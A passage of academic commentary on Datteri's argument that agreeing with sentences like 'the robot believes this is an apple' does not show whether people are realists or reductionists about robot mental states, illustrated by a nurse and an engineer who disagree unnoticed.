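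Datteri's warning about evidence holds even if one rejects his definition. A researcher who asks people to tick "The robot believes that this is an apple" learns that they find the sentence acceptable, but not which of these views they hold. Thellman and Ziemke, whom Datteri quotes, know of no evidence that people's views about whether a robot's mental states are real affect how well they predict its behaviour. Datteri thinks such views may still affect how human a robot seems to people, and so how they treat it. For example, a realist nurse and a reductionist engineer will look for the pills in the same drawer, and may not discover that they disagree until the hospital decides to scrap the robot.
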